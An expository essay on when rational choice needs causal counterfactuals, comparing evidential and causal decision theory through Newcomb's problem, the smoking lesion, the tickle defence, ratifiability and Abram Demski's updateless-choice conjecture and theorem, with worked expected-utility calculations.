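# When does a decision need causal counterfactuals? Conditional expected utility, causal expected utility and updateless choice

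## Two ways to rate an act, and what a case for causal reasoning must show

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know everything that affects the result. In most versions, the agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility. To calculate an act's expected utility, we multiply the probability of each possible outcome by its utility, a number for how much the agent wants it, and add up the results. Since the 1970s two schools have disagreed about which probabilities to use. Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the probability of each outcome given that the agent does the act. In causal decision theory (CDT), an act can change the probability only of things it influences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* includes this requirement in its definition, under which the probabilities must depend on the act causally,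 not just evidentially.

In ordinary choices the two sums nearly always agree. They disagree in a few peculiar cases, which philosophers have debated for fifty years because they bear on whether rational choice needs counterfactuals, meaning statements of what would happen if the agent did something, whether or not it actually does. Rational choice needs them if CDT is right about any of these cases, but ordinary conditional probability is enough if EDT is right about all of them.

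### Seeing and setting

The probability of B given A, written Pr(B | A), is the probability that A and B both hold divided by the probability of A. It is undefined when A has probability zero, which is a problem for acts an agent is sure it will not take.

Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* describes a student deciding whether to study for an exam. She puts her chance of passing at 90% if she studies and 20% if she does not. If she studies, she misses out on fun, and a pass is worth 1 to her and a fail −8. If she does not study, she has fun, and a pass is worth 5 and a fail −2. Studying then rates 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study. Had she used the same probability of passing for both acts, not studying would have rated higher whatever that probability was, because having fun is worth more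 to her whether she passes or fails. Both schools regard that as a mistake. The probability of passing has to depend on the act, and nobody disputes that this is because studying helps students to pass.

Two events can also be correlated when neither causes the other. Low air pressure lowers a barometer's needle and also brings storms, so a low needle is good evidence of a storm even though it doesn't cause one. Pressure is the common cause of both. A causal graph has an arrow from each cause to each of its direct effects, so here one arrow runs from pressure to needle, another runs from pressure to storm, and none joins needle and storm. Suppose pressure is low on 30% of days, the needle always tracks it, and storms follow on 80% of low-pressure days and 10% of other days. Someone who sees a low needle should expect a storm with probability 0.8. Someone who opens the case and pushes the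 needle down should expect one with probability 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31, the same as before the push, because the push has replaced pressure as the cause of the needle's position. Pushing the needle is an intervention, written do(a), which sets a variable from outside and cuts the arrows that normally lead into it.

Someone who already knows the pressure from another instrument learns nothing more about the weather from this needle. Knowing the pressure screens off the needle from the storm, which means that neither is then evidence about the other.

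### The two rules in one notation

Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, adapt a formulation by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow that puts the whole disagreement into a single term. Divide everything that matters to the outcome into factors K, which lie upstream of the act, and factors C, which lie downstream. Downstream factors are those the act influences. Upstream means simply "not downstream", so K takes in the past, but also a stranger's decision in another city at the same moment. With u for utility, the value of an act A is:

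EDT: V(A) = Σ_K Pr(K | A) × Σ_C Pr(C | K, A) × u(K, C, A)

CDT: U(A) = Σ_K Pr(K) × Σ_C Pr(C | K, A) × u(K, C, A)

V(A) is conditional expected utility and U(A) is causal expected utility. Both have the same inner sum, which gives the act's expected utility for each way the upstream facts might be. EDT then weights these possibilities by their probability given the act, while CDT weights them by their unconditional probability.

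The do-operator gives a shorter way to write both formulas. EDT ranks acts by E(U | A), the expected utility given the act, and CDT ranks them by E(U | do(A)), the expected utility under an intervention. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, adopts this version of CDT and describes an intervention as severing the act from all its usual causes. With the arrows into the act removed, the act is no longer evidence about anything upstream, so Pr(K | do(A)) equals Pr(K) and we recover the second formula above. This requires K to include every common cause of the act and its results. If K omits one, the inner sum still reflects some of the evidence that the intervention removes.

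CDT has other formulations, not all of them equivalent. The one in Schwarz's chapter is based on how the world would have gone had the agent acted differently, holding fixed everything up to the moment of the act. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, counts four families of causal theory in the current literature, which differ on problems where the better act depends on what somebody has predicted. All four imply that an agent should do an act if it is better than the alternatives under every upstream possibility.

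Glymour and Meek, in *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), argued that much of the debate is misplaced because it turns on the difference between conditioning on an event and conditioning on an action that brings the event about. Stern's *Decision and Intervention* quotes their diagnosis that the two schools share their norms and differ over whether an intervention occurs when someone decides. On this view, a fact about how decisions come about could settle the dispute. But the most famous case in the field stipulates that fact, and the two schools still disagree.

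### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the case in 1960, and Robert Nozick first discussed it in print in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent wants only money and may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Last night a predictor scanned the agent's brain. It put the million in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing and left the box empty if it predicted two-boxing. It is right about 99% of one-boxers and 99% of two-boxers.

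| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In the causal graph last night's brain state is a common cause. One arrow runs from it to the choice; another runs from it to the prediction, and from there to the contents of the box. No arrow runs from the choice to the contents, so the contents belong to K. The choice is nevertheless strong evidence about them, and EDT counts that evidence:

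One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

CDT assigns the same probability, q, to the million being there whichever choice the agent makes. One-boxing is then worth q × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth q × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more for every value of q, so CDT recommends it whatever q is. If the predictor has the same accuracy p for one-boxers and two-boxers, one-boxing has the higher conditional expected value whenever p exceeds 0.5005, so EDT recommends one-boxing even with a predictor much less accurate than 99%.

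Causalists have an argument for two-boxing that does not mention expected utility. Schwarz's chapter, which traces it to Nozick, describes an imaginary friend who helped to fill the boxes and will signal which choice leaves the agent better off. The friend signals "both" whether the opaque box is empty, since $1,000 beats nothing, or full, since $1,001,000 beats $1,000,000. The agent therefore knows what this better-informed friend would advise, and it seems perverse to ignore that advice merely because the friend does not exist. Evidentialists appeal to past players. Nearly all who took one box left with $1,000,000, nearly all who took both left with $1,000, and the agent is free to choose which group to join.

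### "Why ain'cha rich?"

That appeal to past players is called the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument, after a paper by David Lewis. Weatherson takes his statement of it from Arif Ahmed and Huw Price. On this argument, everyone can see that one-boxing has the higher average return in Newcomb problems, so one-boxing foreseeably does better, and CDT commits its followers to the foreseeably worse option.

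Causalists reply that the comparison lumps together people who faced different choices. Isaacs and Levinstein point out that causalists do better among people who walk into a room with only a thousand dollars, and also among people who walk into a room with a million and a thousand dollars. Evidentialists come out ahead overall only because they tend to walk into better rooms. Schwarz's chapter compares this to air travel, where business class passengers are richer on average than economy passengers, but booking business class doesn't make anyone rich.

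This answer is coherent, though it will not persuade anyone who thinks the choice of room is what is at stake. Weatherson objects instead that the argument also works against EDT. In his game, Chooser sees how a fair coin falls, then announces Up or Down, and a Demon who has not seen the coin tries to guess how it fell. The Demon has reliably predicted Chooser's plan for each side of the coin, and guesses at random if the announcement carries no information. After heads, Up pays Chooser 40 if the Demon guesses right and 400 if the Demon guesses wrong, while Down pays nothing, so everybody plays Up. The theories differ over tails. An agent who plays Down after tails reveals how the coin fell but still gets 44. An agent who plays Up on both sides makes the Demon guess at random, and averages 34 after tails. An agent who follows EDT therefore plays Down after tails.

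This agent loses out when the coin lands heads. Because it says Up only after heads, the Demon can recognise heads too, and the agent gets 40 when it could have had an even chance of 400. Its average over the whole game is 42. An agent following Gallow's version of CDT plays Up after either result and averages 127.

Weatherson does not conclude that EDT is false. The evidentialist would be the richer one if the payoff were below 60 instead of 400, yet that payoff does not affect what either theory recommends after tails, the only place where they differ. He suggests that the comparison of riches measures which theory an agent would have done best to adopt at the outset, and neither EDT nor CDT selects acts on that basis.

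### Choosing the whole plan at the start

An agent could, however, ask that question. A policy is a rule that fixes an act for each observation the agent might make. Weatherson's game has four, one for each way of assigning Up or Down to heads and tails. EDT loses out in this game because it chooses after seeing how the coin landed. An evidentialist who chose among the four policies beforehand would play Up on both sides, because that policy is worth 127 and the one EDT follows step by step is worth 42.

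In *Smoking Lesion Steelman* (2017), Abram Demski, who writes on decision theory for the online forum LessWrong, calls an agent updateless if it chooses a policy as soon as it comes into existence and keeps to it from then on. Updateless EDT selects the policy π with the highest E(U | π), and updateless CDT selects the one with the highest E(U | do(π)). Both expectations use the agent's beliefs from before any observation, which are called the updateless perspective. Demski notes that he uses the word more narrowly than its inventors, whose updateless decision theory also contained a special module for reasoning about mathematical facts.

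CDT's answer in Newcomb's problem changes if the agent chooses its policy before the scan, because the policy then helps to shape the brain state that the predictor reads, and so affects what is in the box. Intervening on the policy gives expected payoffs of $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, the same figures that EDT gives. Isaacs and Levinstein mention a theory of Christopher Meacham's that recommends one-boxing for a similar reason, namely that agents should do what they would have wanted to bind themselves to at the start of their lives. But if the predictor worked from something older than the agent, such as its parents' genes, even the first choice of policy couldn't affect the contents, and updateless CDT would again recommend taking both boxes.

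### Demski's conjecture

*Smoking Lesion Steelman* opens with a conjecture that Demski presents only as plausible. He suggests that every example he had seen that seems to require causal reasoning is more properly solved by finding the right updateless perspective and taking the act or policy with the highest conditional expected utility from there. The theory to build would then be updateless EDT, though he reports that the common wisdom among his colleagues favoured updateless CDT. In *CDT=EDT?*, his summary of the series of posts that followed, he says he changed his mind in the middle of 2017, when he examined his reasons for thinking that decision theory needs causality and found grounds to reject all of them.

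If the conjecture holds, decision theory does not need a separate account of counterfactuals. This would simplify it considerably, because conditional probability has a one-line definition, while philosophers have disagreed about causation for centuries. Schwarz's chapter counts this difference as an advantage of EDT and quotes Bertrand Russell's wish to expel the word "cause" from philosophy. Counterfactuals are even harder to define for the agents that interest Demski. A computer program that reasons about its own choice has to consider what would follow if its code returned an output that, mathematically, it does not return. This supposition is called a logical counterfactual. In *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 2)*, Demski (2018) attributes the slow progress on logical counterfactuals partly to the difficulty of defining mathematically what makes one good. He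 considers one property beyond dispute, which is that supposing something true should return the truth. For example, supposing that 2 + 2 = 4 should leave arithmetic unchanged.

A list of solved cases can't establish the conjecture, because a single good counterexample would refute it. Demski supplied a candidate in the same post, a story about robots that do not know their own preferences. The word "right" is somewhat vague, so someone who could choose a new perspective for each example, after seeing which answer it gives, could defend the conjecture against any counterexample.

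### Five conditions on a convincing case

Demski never says what a good case would look like, but he rejects several candidates in his posts, and the reasons he gives amount to five conditions.

1. Both rules work from the same probability model.
2. The correlations in the story can hold among agents who follow EDT.
3. Followers of CDT do not predictably end up poorer.
4. The difference remains when EDT chooses its policy in advance.
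5. The difference does not come from a defective agent design.

EDT and CDT should be compared using a shared model, because it would be no objection to EDT that it chose badly from worse information. *Smoking Lesion Steelman* gives the EDT agent a probability distribution and the CDT agent a distribution plus causal beliefs. It is easy to leave out information that the EDT agent should have, as an example from a commenter on the post shows. An agent may attempt a mission worth 100 if it succeeds and −1,000 if it fails. The agent thinks success and failure equally likely, but it can first run a computation that lowers its payoff by 10 and moves its estimate of success to either 1% or 99%. Computing first is worth 34.5, and attempting the mission blind is worth −450. The commenter argued that EDT goes wrong because agents attempt missions only after good news. Conditional on an attempt, the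 computation must have returned 99%, so an immediate attempt appears to be worth 89. Demski replied that EDT conditions on everything the agent knows, including that it has not run the computation. When the model includes that fact, EDT values the blind attempt at −450 and computes first. The commenter later decided that the example had conflated two things.

A shared model also limits which probabilities the evidentialist may use. Vassend points out that if both sides may justify their probabilities however they like, EDT and CDT no longer differ, because an evidentialist can always choose conditional probabilities that match the causal ones. In *CDT=EDT=UDT* (2019), Demski recalls that once he was pedantic about how to represent a decision problem, he could make the two rules disagree only by doing things so strange that the comparison no longer seemed fair.

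Philosophers disagree about how much has to match. Ian Wells has described a two-stage game in which followers of EDT end up poorer than followers of CDT. Isaacs and Levinstein, siding with Ahmed, object that the two groups have different beliefs about what they will do at the second stage, so they do not face the same problem at the first. Weatherson answers that Newcomb's problem is also unfair by this standard, because the causalist expects an empty box and the evidentialist a full one. We can use the two formulas to distinguish the cases. In Newcomb's problem, the agents can agree on Pr(K | A) and Pr(C | K, A) and differ only in how likely they think each of their own acts is. In Wells's game, the later choice is one of the consequences of the earlier one, so the agents also disagree about Pr(C | K, A). A workable version of the condition is that the agents must agree on those two terms,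 and Newcomb's problem is still fair by that standard.

The requirement that the correlations can hold among followers of EDT rules out stories in which following EDT would remove the correlation. Demski directs this objection at the smoking lesion, in which a hidden lesion causes both smoking and cancer. The story needs people with the lesion to smoke more, but EDT recommends that everyone who hears the story abstain. The requirement also matters for Newcomb's problem. If every follower of EDT takes one box, they take two only by mistake, and the figure of $11,000 assumes that the predictor foresees these mistakes as well as it foresees decisions. Demski reports in *CDT=EDT?* that EDT does not always behave in such problems as people say. A causalist may reply that a theory of rational choice should advise everyone, including people who have never followed it, and that a statistic gathered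 from the general public is a good place to start. The reply has some force, but the question then becomes whether that statistic is evidence about this particular agent, who has information about itself that the statistic leaves out.

Causalists reject the condition about riches. Demski thinks it defeats the original case for CDT, and he finds it surprising that Newcomb's problem ever motivated a theory whose followers leave it with a thousand dollars. Causalists don't see that result as a failure. Schwarz's commentary on a book of Ahmed's, *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, states their principle that an agent should not choose an act it knows would leave it worse off than some identifiable alternative. One-boxers always violate this principle. They get more money because the predictor rewards people who choose that way, and Weatherson's game shows that a different set-up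 can reward causalists. Causalists therefore think that Newcomb's problem already refutes Demski's conjecture, and that an updateless agent that one-boxes has only arranged in advance to make a mistake. A case that meets the condition would still be useful to both sides, because evidentialists could not dismiss it on the grounds that causalists end up with less money.

A more radical objection applies to the whole list. In *How to not do decision theory backwards* (2026), Anthony DiGiovanni thinks it is a mistake to start from a verdict about what one should choose and use it to justify claims about how to make decisions. The conditions about correlations and a shared model hold up fairly well against this objection, since they concern whether a story is consistent and a comparison is fair, but the condition about riches does not.

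The conjecture itself implies that the difference must survive advance choice. Before 2017 Demski had regarded XOR blackmail, in which an extortioner's letter reaches only certain people, as the main effective argument against EDT. He dropped it because updateless EDT also refuses to pay, and he wanted agents to be updateless in any case. The 2018 post repeats his judgement that updateless choice, not CDT, should resolve the problem. A causalist can fairly ask why the timing of the choice should get the credit, since CDT correctly refuses to pay without any change of timing. By 2019 Demski had doubts too. *CDT=EDT=UDT* describes how he had kept his treatment of counterfactuals simple by blaming every hard problem on the difficulty of being updateless, and calls that view very likely wrong.

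Faulty design is the hardest of the five to judge, because it needs a standard of good design that neither school has supplied. Demski concedes that his robots, which cannot observe their own preferences, are badly built, and he says he would like an example without such an obvious defect. But he also thinks they are a fair model of one kind of human ignorance, and people need advice about what to do whether or not they are well designed. The robots draw on an idea he remembers from a paper on CDT that he could not trace. The idea is that an ideal agent could condition on every input to its own decision, and then the two rules would agree. Real agents can't do this, so CDT corrects for it by cutting the links that those inputs would screen off if they were known.

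## When self-knowledge makes the two calculations agree

In the early 1980s, before Demski's posts, philosophers defended EDT by arguing that self-knowledge could reconcile the two rules. A medical example shows most simply how this works. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, by Schwarz, recounts that tobacco companies in the 1950s responded to the news that smokers get more cancer by suggesting that a gene causes both the desire to smoke and the disease. Smoking does cause cancer, but the companies' story provides a version of Newcomb's problem without a predictor.

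### The smoking lesion

Suppose half of all people have a certain lesion. Of those who have it, 80% smoke and 90% get cancer. Of those who don't, 20% smoke and 10% get cancer. Smoking itself does no harm, so within each group smokers get cancer no more often than abstainers. Smoking is worth 10 and cancer −100.

Out of every 100 people 50 smoke, and 40 of those 50 have the lesion. A smoker therefore gets cancer with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and an abstainer with probability 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. The conditional expected utilities are:

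Smoke: 10 − 0.74 × 100 = −64

Abstain: −0.26 × 100 = −26

CDT uses the unconditional probability of cancer, 0.5, for both acts. Smoking then has an expected utility of −40 and abstaining −50, so CDT recommends smoking and EDT recommends abstaining.

The case appeals even to people who would take one box in Newcomb's problem, because abstaining from smoking protects nobody. Evidentialists also can't argue, as they do in Newcomb's problem, that followers of their theory end up richer. Causalists smoke and evidentialists don't, so if the lesion is equally common in both groups, causalists come out 10 ahead on average.

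### The tickle defence

The story leaves out how the lesion causes people to smoke. Suppose it does so by producing a craving, which 90% of people with the lesion and 10% of people without it feel. Suppose also that 87.5% of people with the craving smoke, compared with 12.5% of people without it. These figures reproduce the original 80% and 20%.

Someone who notices the craving should put the probability of having the lesion at 0.9, and of cancer at 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Since the lesion affects smoking only through the craving, the craving screens off the act from the lesion, and smoking adds no further evidence. Smoking is now worth 10 − 82 = −72 and abstaining −82. For someone who feels no craving but would still enjoy a cigarette, the figures are −8 and −18. Smoking is better by 10 in both cases, as in the CDT calculation. This argument is called the tickle defence because it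 treats the craving as a tickle that the agent can feel before choosing.

In 1981 and 1982, Ellery Eells gave a more general form of the defence that doesn't depend on any particular sensation. *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger 2023) quotes its central assumption that a common cause leads a rational person to an act only by giving that person beliefs and desires that make the act look best. An agent who knows its own beliefs and desires then already has all the evidence about the common cause that its act could supply. Philosophers call this kind of self-knowledge a metatickle. The defence also applies to Newcomb's problem, where both the choice and the prediction depend on the agent's beliefs and desires, so Eells concluded that EDT recommends taking both boxes.

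That argument relies on a view about how common causes behave, which a critic might reject. In *Common Causes and Decision Theory*, Eells and Sober (1986) tried to defend EDT without that view, arguing instead from the nature of rational deliberation.

### Could the correlation exist?

Demski's objection to the smoking lesion, that the correlation could not hold among followers of EDT, leads to the same verdict by a different argument. Suppose everyone in a population follows EDT, starts from the figures above and abstains, except that each person smokes by mistake with some small probability unrelated to the lesion. Half the smokers and half the abstainers then have the lesion, so smoking is no longer evidence of it. The conditional expected utility of smoking rises to −40, against −50 for abstaining, and anyone who updates the figures will start to smoke. Once nearly everyone smokes, the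 few who abstain by mistake are again a random sample, so smoking still has the higher conditional expected utility.

This objection could easily prove too much, because most of what we know about falling off cliffs also comes from people who weren't following EDT, and no evidentialist ignores it. But an evidentialist can distinguish the two cases using probabilities alone. In the lesion story, smoking is irrelevant to somebody's cancer once we know why they smoke, whereas jumping off a cliff is still relevant to their injuries even if we know why they jumped.

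Richard Jeffrey, whose book *The Logic of Decision* (1965) set out the modern form of EDT, eventually doubted that such cases involve decisions at all. His chapter *Decision* uses a hypothesis that the statistician R. A. Fisher took seriously in 1959, that a gene variant promotes both smoking and cancer. In Jeffrey's version, 90% of people with the bad variant keep smoking, as do 50% of people with the good one. A smoker who thinks it 30% likely that they have the bad variant should rate continuing 1.8 below quitting. If the smoker learned which variant they had, continuing would rate higher than quitting, by 4.2 with the bad variant and by 4.96 with the good one. Jeffrey agreed that continuing is the wiser course. But he added that if the genes really do fix the odds of continuing at 9:1 or 1:1, the smoker has nothing left to decide and is only waiting to find out which odds apply.

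That seems too quick to dismiss every such case, since people with strong inclinations still deliberate, and sometimes deliberating changes what they do. But Jeffrey is right that there is a tension in the story. The lesion must influence smoking enough to maintain the correlation while leaving the smoker free to choose.

### Unobserved causes

The tickle defence is an instance of a general fact about causal graphs. In such a graph, the direct causes of a variable screen it off from everything that it doesn't influence. If Z stands for all the direct causes of an act A, and K for the upstream factors, then

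Pr(K | A, Z) = Pr(K | Z).

An EDT agent that has observed Z weights the upstream possibilities by the left-hand side, and a CDT agent with the same information weights them by the right-hand side. The weights are equal, so the two calculations must agree. They can differ only if the act has a direct cause that the agent hasn't observed and that is also relevant to something the agent cares about.

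Any argument between the two schools therefore depends on hidden causes, meaning causes of the act that the agent doesn't observe. Examples are an unnoticed craving, last night's brain state or, when a program plays against a copy of itself, the computation that both copies run. An agent can rarely observe all of these, but it doesn't have to if it knows some fact that comes between them and the act in the causal chain, as the craving comes between the lesion and smoking. The agent's own decision is an obvious choice for that fact.

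### Ratifiability

In the early 1980s Jeffrey proposed that an agent test each option by supposing that it has already decided on that option. The option is ratifiable if, on that supposition, it still rates at least as high as every alternative. Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, quotes Jeffrey's slogan for the rule: "Choose for the person you expect to be when you have chosen."

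Two prisoners who think alike illustrate the test. If both confess, each gets −4, and if both stay silent, each gets −1. If only one confesses, that prisoner gets 0 and the other gets −10. Each regards their own choice as a nearly certain sign of the other's, so plain EDT values silence at about −1 and confession at about −4, and recommends silence.

A prisoner who has decided to stay silent is nearly certain that the other will stay silent too. If the prisoner then confessed by a slip, the slip would be no evidence about the other, so confessing would yield 0 and silence −1, and silence fails the test. A prisoner who has decided to confess expects the other to confess, and compares −4 for confessing with −10 for silence. Confession therefore passes, and it is also CDT's answer.

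Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, precisely defines an act as ratifiable if it has the highest causal expected utility given what the agent would believe on learning that it does that act. This definition is a problem for anyone who hoped to avoid causation, because it works only after someone has sorted the facts into acts and states that the acts don't influence. Skyrms points out that after this sorting, an agent might as well calculate causal expected utility directly.

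### Demski's theorem

In October 2017 Demski proved, under five assumptions, that the two rules agree for agents that know their own mixed strategies. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each available act, as when someone decides by rolling a die.

1. Both agents have the same causal graph with the same probabilities.
2. Each agent gives an act more than some minimum probability ε only if no other act rates higher by its own rule.
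3. Every act has at least probability ε. This is exploration, and only EDT needs it, because its conditional probabilities would otherwise be undefined for some acts.
4. When the agent rates its acts, it knows which mixed strategy it has. This is Jeffrey's requirement applied to mixed strategies.
5. The mixed strategy is the only direct cause of the act.

The fifth assumption makes the strategy D the only direct cause of the act A, so D screens off A from everything upstream, and Pr(K | A, D) = Pr(K | D) for each upstream possibility K. The fourth assumption means that the agent already knows D, so the weight of each upstream possibility is the same under EDT and CDT, and so is the rating of each act. A strategy that satisfies the second assumption under one rule therefore satisfies it under the other, so both rules have the same consistent strategies.

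Demski regards this as a version of the tickle defence. It requires less self-knowledge than Eells's version, since the agent only has to know what it is likely to do, not its beliefs and desires. A program that can read its own code might know this, as might a person with long experience of similar situations.

The result is weaker than "CDT = EDT", because it doesn't guarantee that the two agents will do the same thing. When several strategies are consistent, the agents may settle on different ones. Demski also had to explain why his agents rate acts even though they have a strategy. If they rated strategies, EDT would treat each strategy as evidence about its causes and the disagreement would return. He answers that an agent that already knows its strategy gives every other strategy probability zero, so it can't condition on them.

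Demski also considers agents that are slightly unsure of their strategy, but sure that every strategy they might have gives each act nearly the same probability as their true strategy does. By acting, such an agent learns a little about its strategy, and so about the strategy's causes. The two ratings can therefore differ, but the difference shrinks as the uncertainty does.

### Two boxes for everyone

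The theorem is awkward for evidentialists who favour taking one box. Suppose that the predictor in Newcomb's problem reads the agent's mixed strategy and puts the million in the opaque box if one-boxing is the likelier act. An EDT agent that knows it is 99% likely to take one box can be sure that the million is there, so one box is worth $1,000,000 and both are worth $1,001,000. The agent therefore gives a 99% chance to the lower-rated act, which violates the second assumption. An agent that knows it is 99% likely to take both boxes can be sure that the opaque box is empty, so both boxes are worth $1,000 and the opaque box alone is worth nothing. Its strategy is consistent, and the same reasoning rules out any strategy that gives two-boxing a lower probability.

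Eells would have been content with this, because he thought two-boxing was correct and wanted to show that EDT could recommend it. Demski counts two-boxing against CDT, so for him it is a serious problem. He accepted it, and concluded that introspective agents have only one kind of counterfactual, which gives poor results in Newcomb's problem and the prisoners' dilemma. He proposed handling those problems in other ways, such as updateless choice and bargaining. This keeps the smoking lesion from being a counterexample to his conjecture, but he must then rely on choosing a policy in advance whenever he wants the agent to one-box or cooperate.

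An evidentialist who wants the million without choosing in advance has to reject one of the assumptions, most naturally the fifth. Suppose a group of agents all plan to take both boxes but slip 1% of the time. The only one-boxers among them are those who slipped. A predictor that uses only the agents' strategies leaves the opaque box empty for the whole group, so it is wrong about every one-boxer. To be right about 99% of one-boxers, as the usual story requires, it would also have to predict the slips.

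### Can deliberation produce the knowledge?

Demski assumes that the agent knows its strategy, but deliberation might not produce that knowledge, as Skyrms found in the 1980s. In his model, which Huttegger describes in detail, an agent facing Newcomb's problem starts undecided. As it deliberates, it becomes more likely to choose whichever act EDT currently rates higher. As it becomes surer of what it will do, its choice becomes weaker evidence of what the opaque box contains, in line with Eells's idea.

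While the agent is undecided, the link between its choice and the million is strong, so it leans towards taking one box. As it grows more confident that it will do so, the link weakens, until the million is only 0.001 more probable given one-boxing than given two-boxing. That difference is worth $1,000, the same amount the transparent box adds, so the two acts have equal expected utility and deliberation stops. The agent ends up nearly certain to take one box, a result no causalist would accept.

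Huttegger thinks the agent in this model stops deliberating too early. Rating the two options equally is no reason to stop while the choice is still evidence about what is in the box, because the agent can keep learning about its own attitudes. If further reflection keeps weakening that evidence, two-boxing gets the higher rating, and every path of deliberation in Huttegger's model ends in taking both boxes. This seems a reasonable repair, but it assumes that reflection will eventually uncover everything relevant, which Huttegger says it won't always do.

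Sobel objects that deliberation can remove the evidential link and still lead the agent astray. In his Popcorn Problem, an agent in a cinema is nearly sure that the vendor has sold out. The word POPCORN flashes on the screen, too fast for anyone to notice, if and only if there is popcorn. The agent is suggestible and expects to go to the lobby if and only if the signal has its effect. Going would therefore be a nearly certain sign that there is popcorn, so EDT rates going above staying. Noticing this, the agent expects to go, becomes convinced that there must be popcorn, and rates going higher still. By the end the agent is sure that there is popcorn whether or not it goes, so going provides no further evidence of popcorn, and the causal calculation favours going too. Yet the agent began with excellent reason to think that the popcorn had sold out, and changed its mind only because of how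 it ranked the acts.

An evidentialist can answer that this person has misunderstood the evidence. Going to the lobby is a sign of popcorn when someone goes because of the signal, but someone who goes because of a calculation has no reason to credit the signal. Sobel also allows for a version in which the manager reliably predicts who will come and stocks popcorn accordingly. The evidentialist can't give the same answer there, but it is also much less obvious that going is a mistake, since people who go nearly always find popcorn. Even so, the example shows that the two calculations can agree at the end of deliberation without giving the right answer about what to do at the start.

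### Agents who cannot look inside

David Lewis accepted that the tickle defence works for fully rational agents, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. He objected, in a passage Huttegger quotes, that decision theory should also advise the partly rational. Something besides their beliefs and desires may influence their choices, or they may be unable to tell how strong those beliefs and desires are before they act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul Horwich raised a related difficulty. An agent might know all its beliefs and desires and still doubt that it chooses by maximising expected utility, in which case it could learn something new from its choice.

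Huttegger replies that every decision theory needs inputs. A causalist has to identify and weigh all the relevant causal relationships, and a limited agent may fail at that too. Huttegger thinks we should compare the best versions of the two theories and leave aside how well a particular agent can carry them out. On this approach, the theories agree for any agent that acts with what he calls integrity, meaning that its choice depends only on its beliefs, its desires and the decision rule it endorses. They can disagree when the agent thinks the predictor knows more about the agent's decision-making than the agent does.

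The reply is fair, though a lack of self-knowledge causes more trouble for EDT than for causal decision theory. An agent with poor insight into itself may have inaccurate probabilities under either rule, but only EDT then gives it a reason to choose an act for what the act would reveal. In the lesion case, an EDT agent who can't detect the craving will give up a harmless pleasure to avoid bad news, while a causalist with the same poor insight won't. So the defence works for EDT as an account of ideal choice, but Lewis's objection stands if we want a theory that ordinary people can use.

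### Can the world track the agent's dice?

The fifth assumption may fail even for an agent with perfect insight, because the agent's environment may be correlated with its slips or random choices. Bas van Fraassen put this point to Jeffrey using the two prisoners. Suppose that whatever might keep one prisoner silent after deciding to confess would probably keep the other silent too. A prisoner who has decided to confess then compares −4 for confessing with −1 for staying silent, so confession is no longer ratifiable and silence is. Jeffrey was sure that confessing was still right, and he gave up ratifiability as a general rule.

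Sobel finds the example far-fetched, because only accidents such as a stroke could stop someone from carrying out a final decision, and there is little reason to expect two prisoners to have strokes together. He still thinks a bare possibility is enough to refute a general principle.

Skyrms proved that the two calculations can't always be made to agree if a predictor is certain to be right. His Nice Demon pays 1 if it correctly predicted the first act, 2 if it correctly predicted the second, and nothing if it was wrong. Up to the moment of choice, EDT rates the acts at 1 and 2. An agent that ends up choosing the first act is by then sure that the demon predicted it, so CDT rates the acts at 1 and 0. Skyrms showed that no coherent and continuous process of deliberation closes this gap for every set of starting beliefs. Demski's theorem doesn't apply here, since a demon that can't be wrong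 must also foresee every random slip. In a note on another example, Skyrms wondered whether a demon might predict the outcome of an agent's randomisation.

The assumption looks safe for the smoking lesion, because a lesion can't influence a die. But predictors in philosophical stories can have whatever powers the author gives them. Demski later became much less optimistic about his result for a reason of this kind. XOR blackmail depends on a prediction of the act itself and doesn't fit the theorem's framework.

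### What is left once the defence is granted

Many people who write about decision theory online now doubt that the smoking lesion separates the two theories. The forum post *The Smoking Lesion Doesn't Really Distinguish EDT from CDT* gives the usual reason, which is that cancer is correlated with enjoying smoking and people can tell whether they enjoy it. One commenter added that if the lesion affects someone's ability to reason, the problem isn't well defined, because that person may be unable to carry out some of the strategies being discussed.

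Someone later asked on LessWrong whether EDT makes any wrong decisions once we allow for the tickle defence. The questioner had tried to build an example in which a law of physics affects both the number of planets and whether people like chewing gum, but judged that it failed. The law could influence gum-chewing only through evolved tastes and impulses, and an agent that knows its own thinking has already taken those into account. Someone replied with a card game in which a player benefits from having been willing to hide a low card. The problem in that game arises because the player chooses after seeing the card.

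The questioner also described an agent that reasons using EDT but, a fixed percentage of the time, ignores the result and acts on impulse. Its impulses might be correlated with anything, including a lesion, so its final act can be evidence of the lesion even if it understands its own reasoning perfectly. The questioner proposed that the agent see itself as choosing the conclusion of its reasoning, not the movement that follows. The lesion is equally likely given either conclusion, so reaching one rather than the other is not bad news. But this works only if the hidden cause affects the agent after it has finished reasoning. If the cause also shapes the preferences that go into the reasoning, and the agent can't observe those preferences, the conclusion becomes evidence of the cause.

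## Agents who do not know their own preferences

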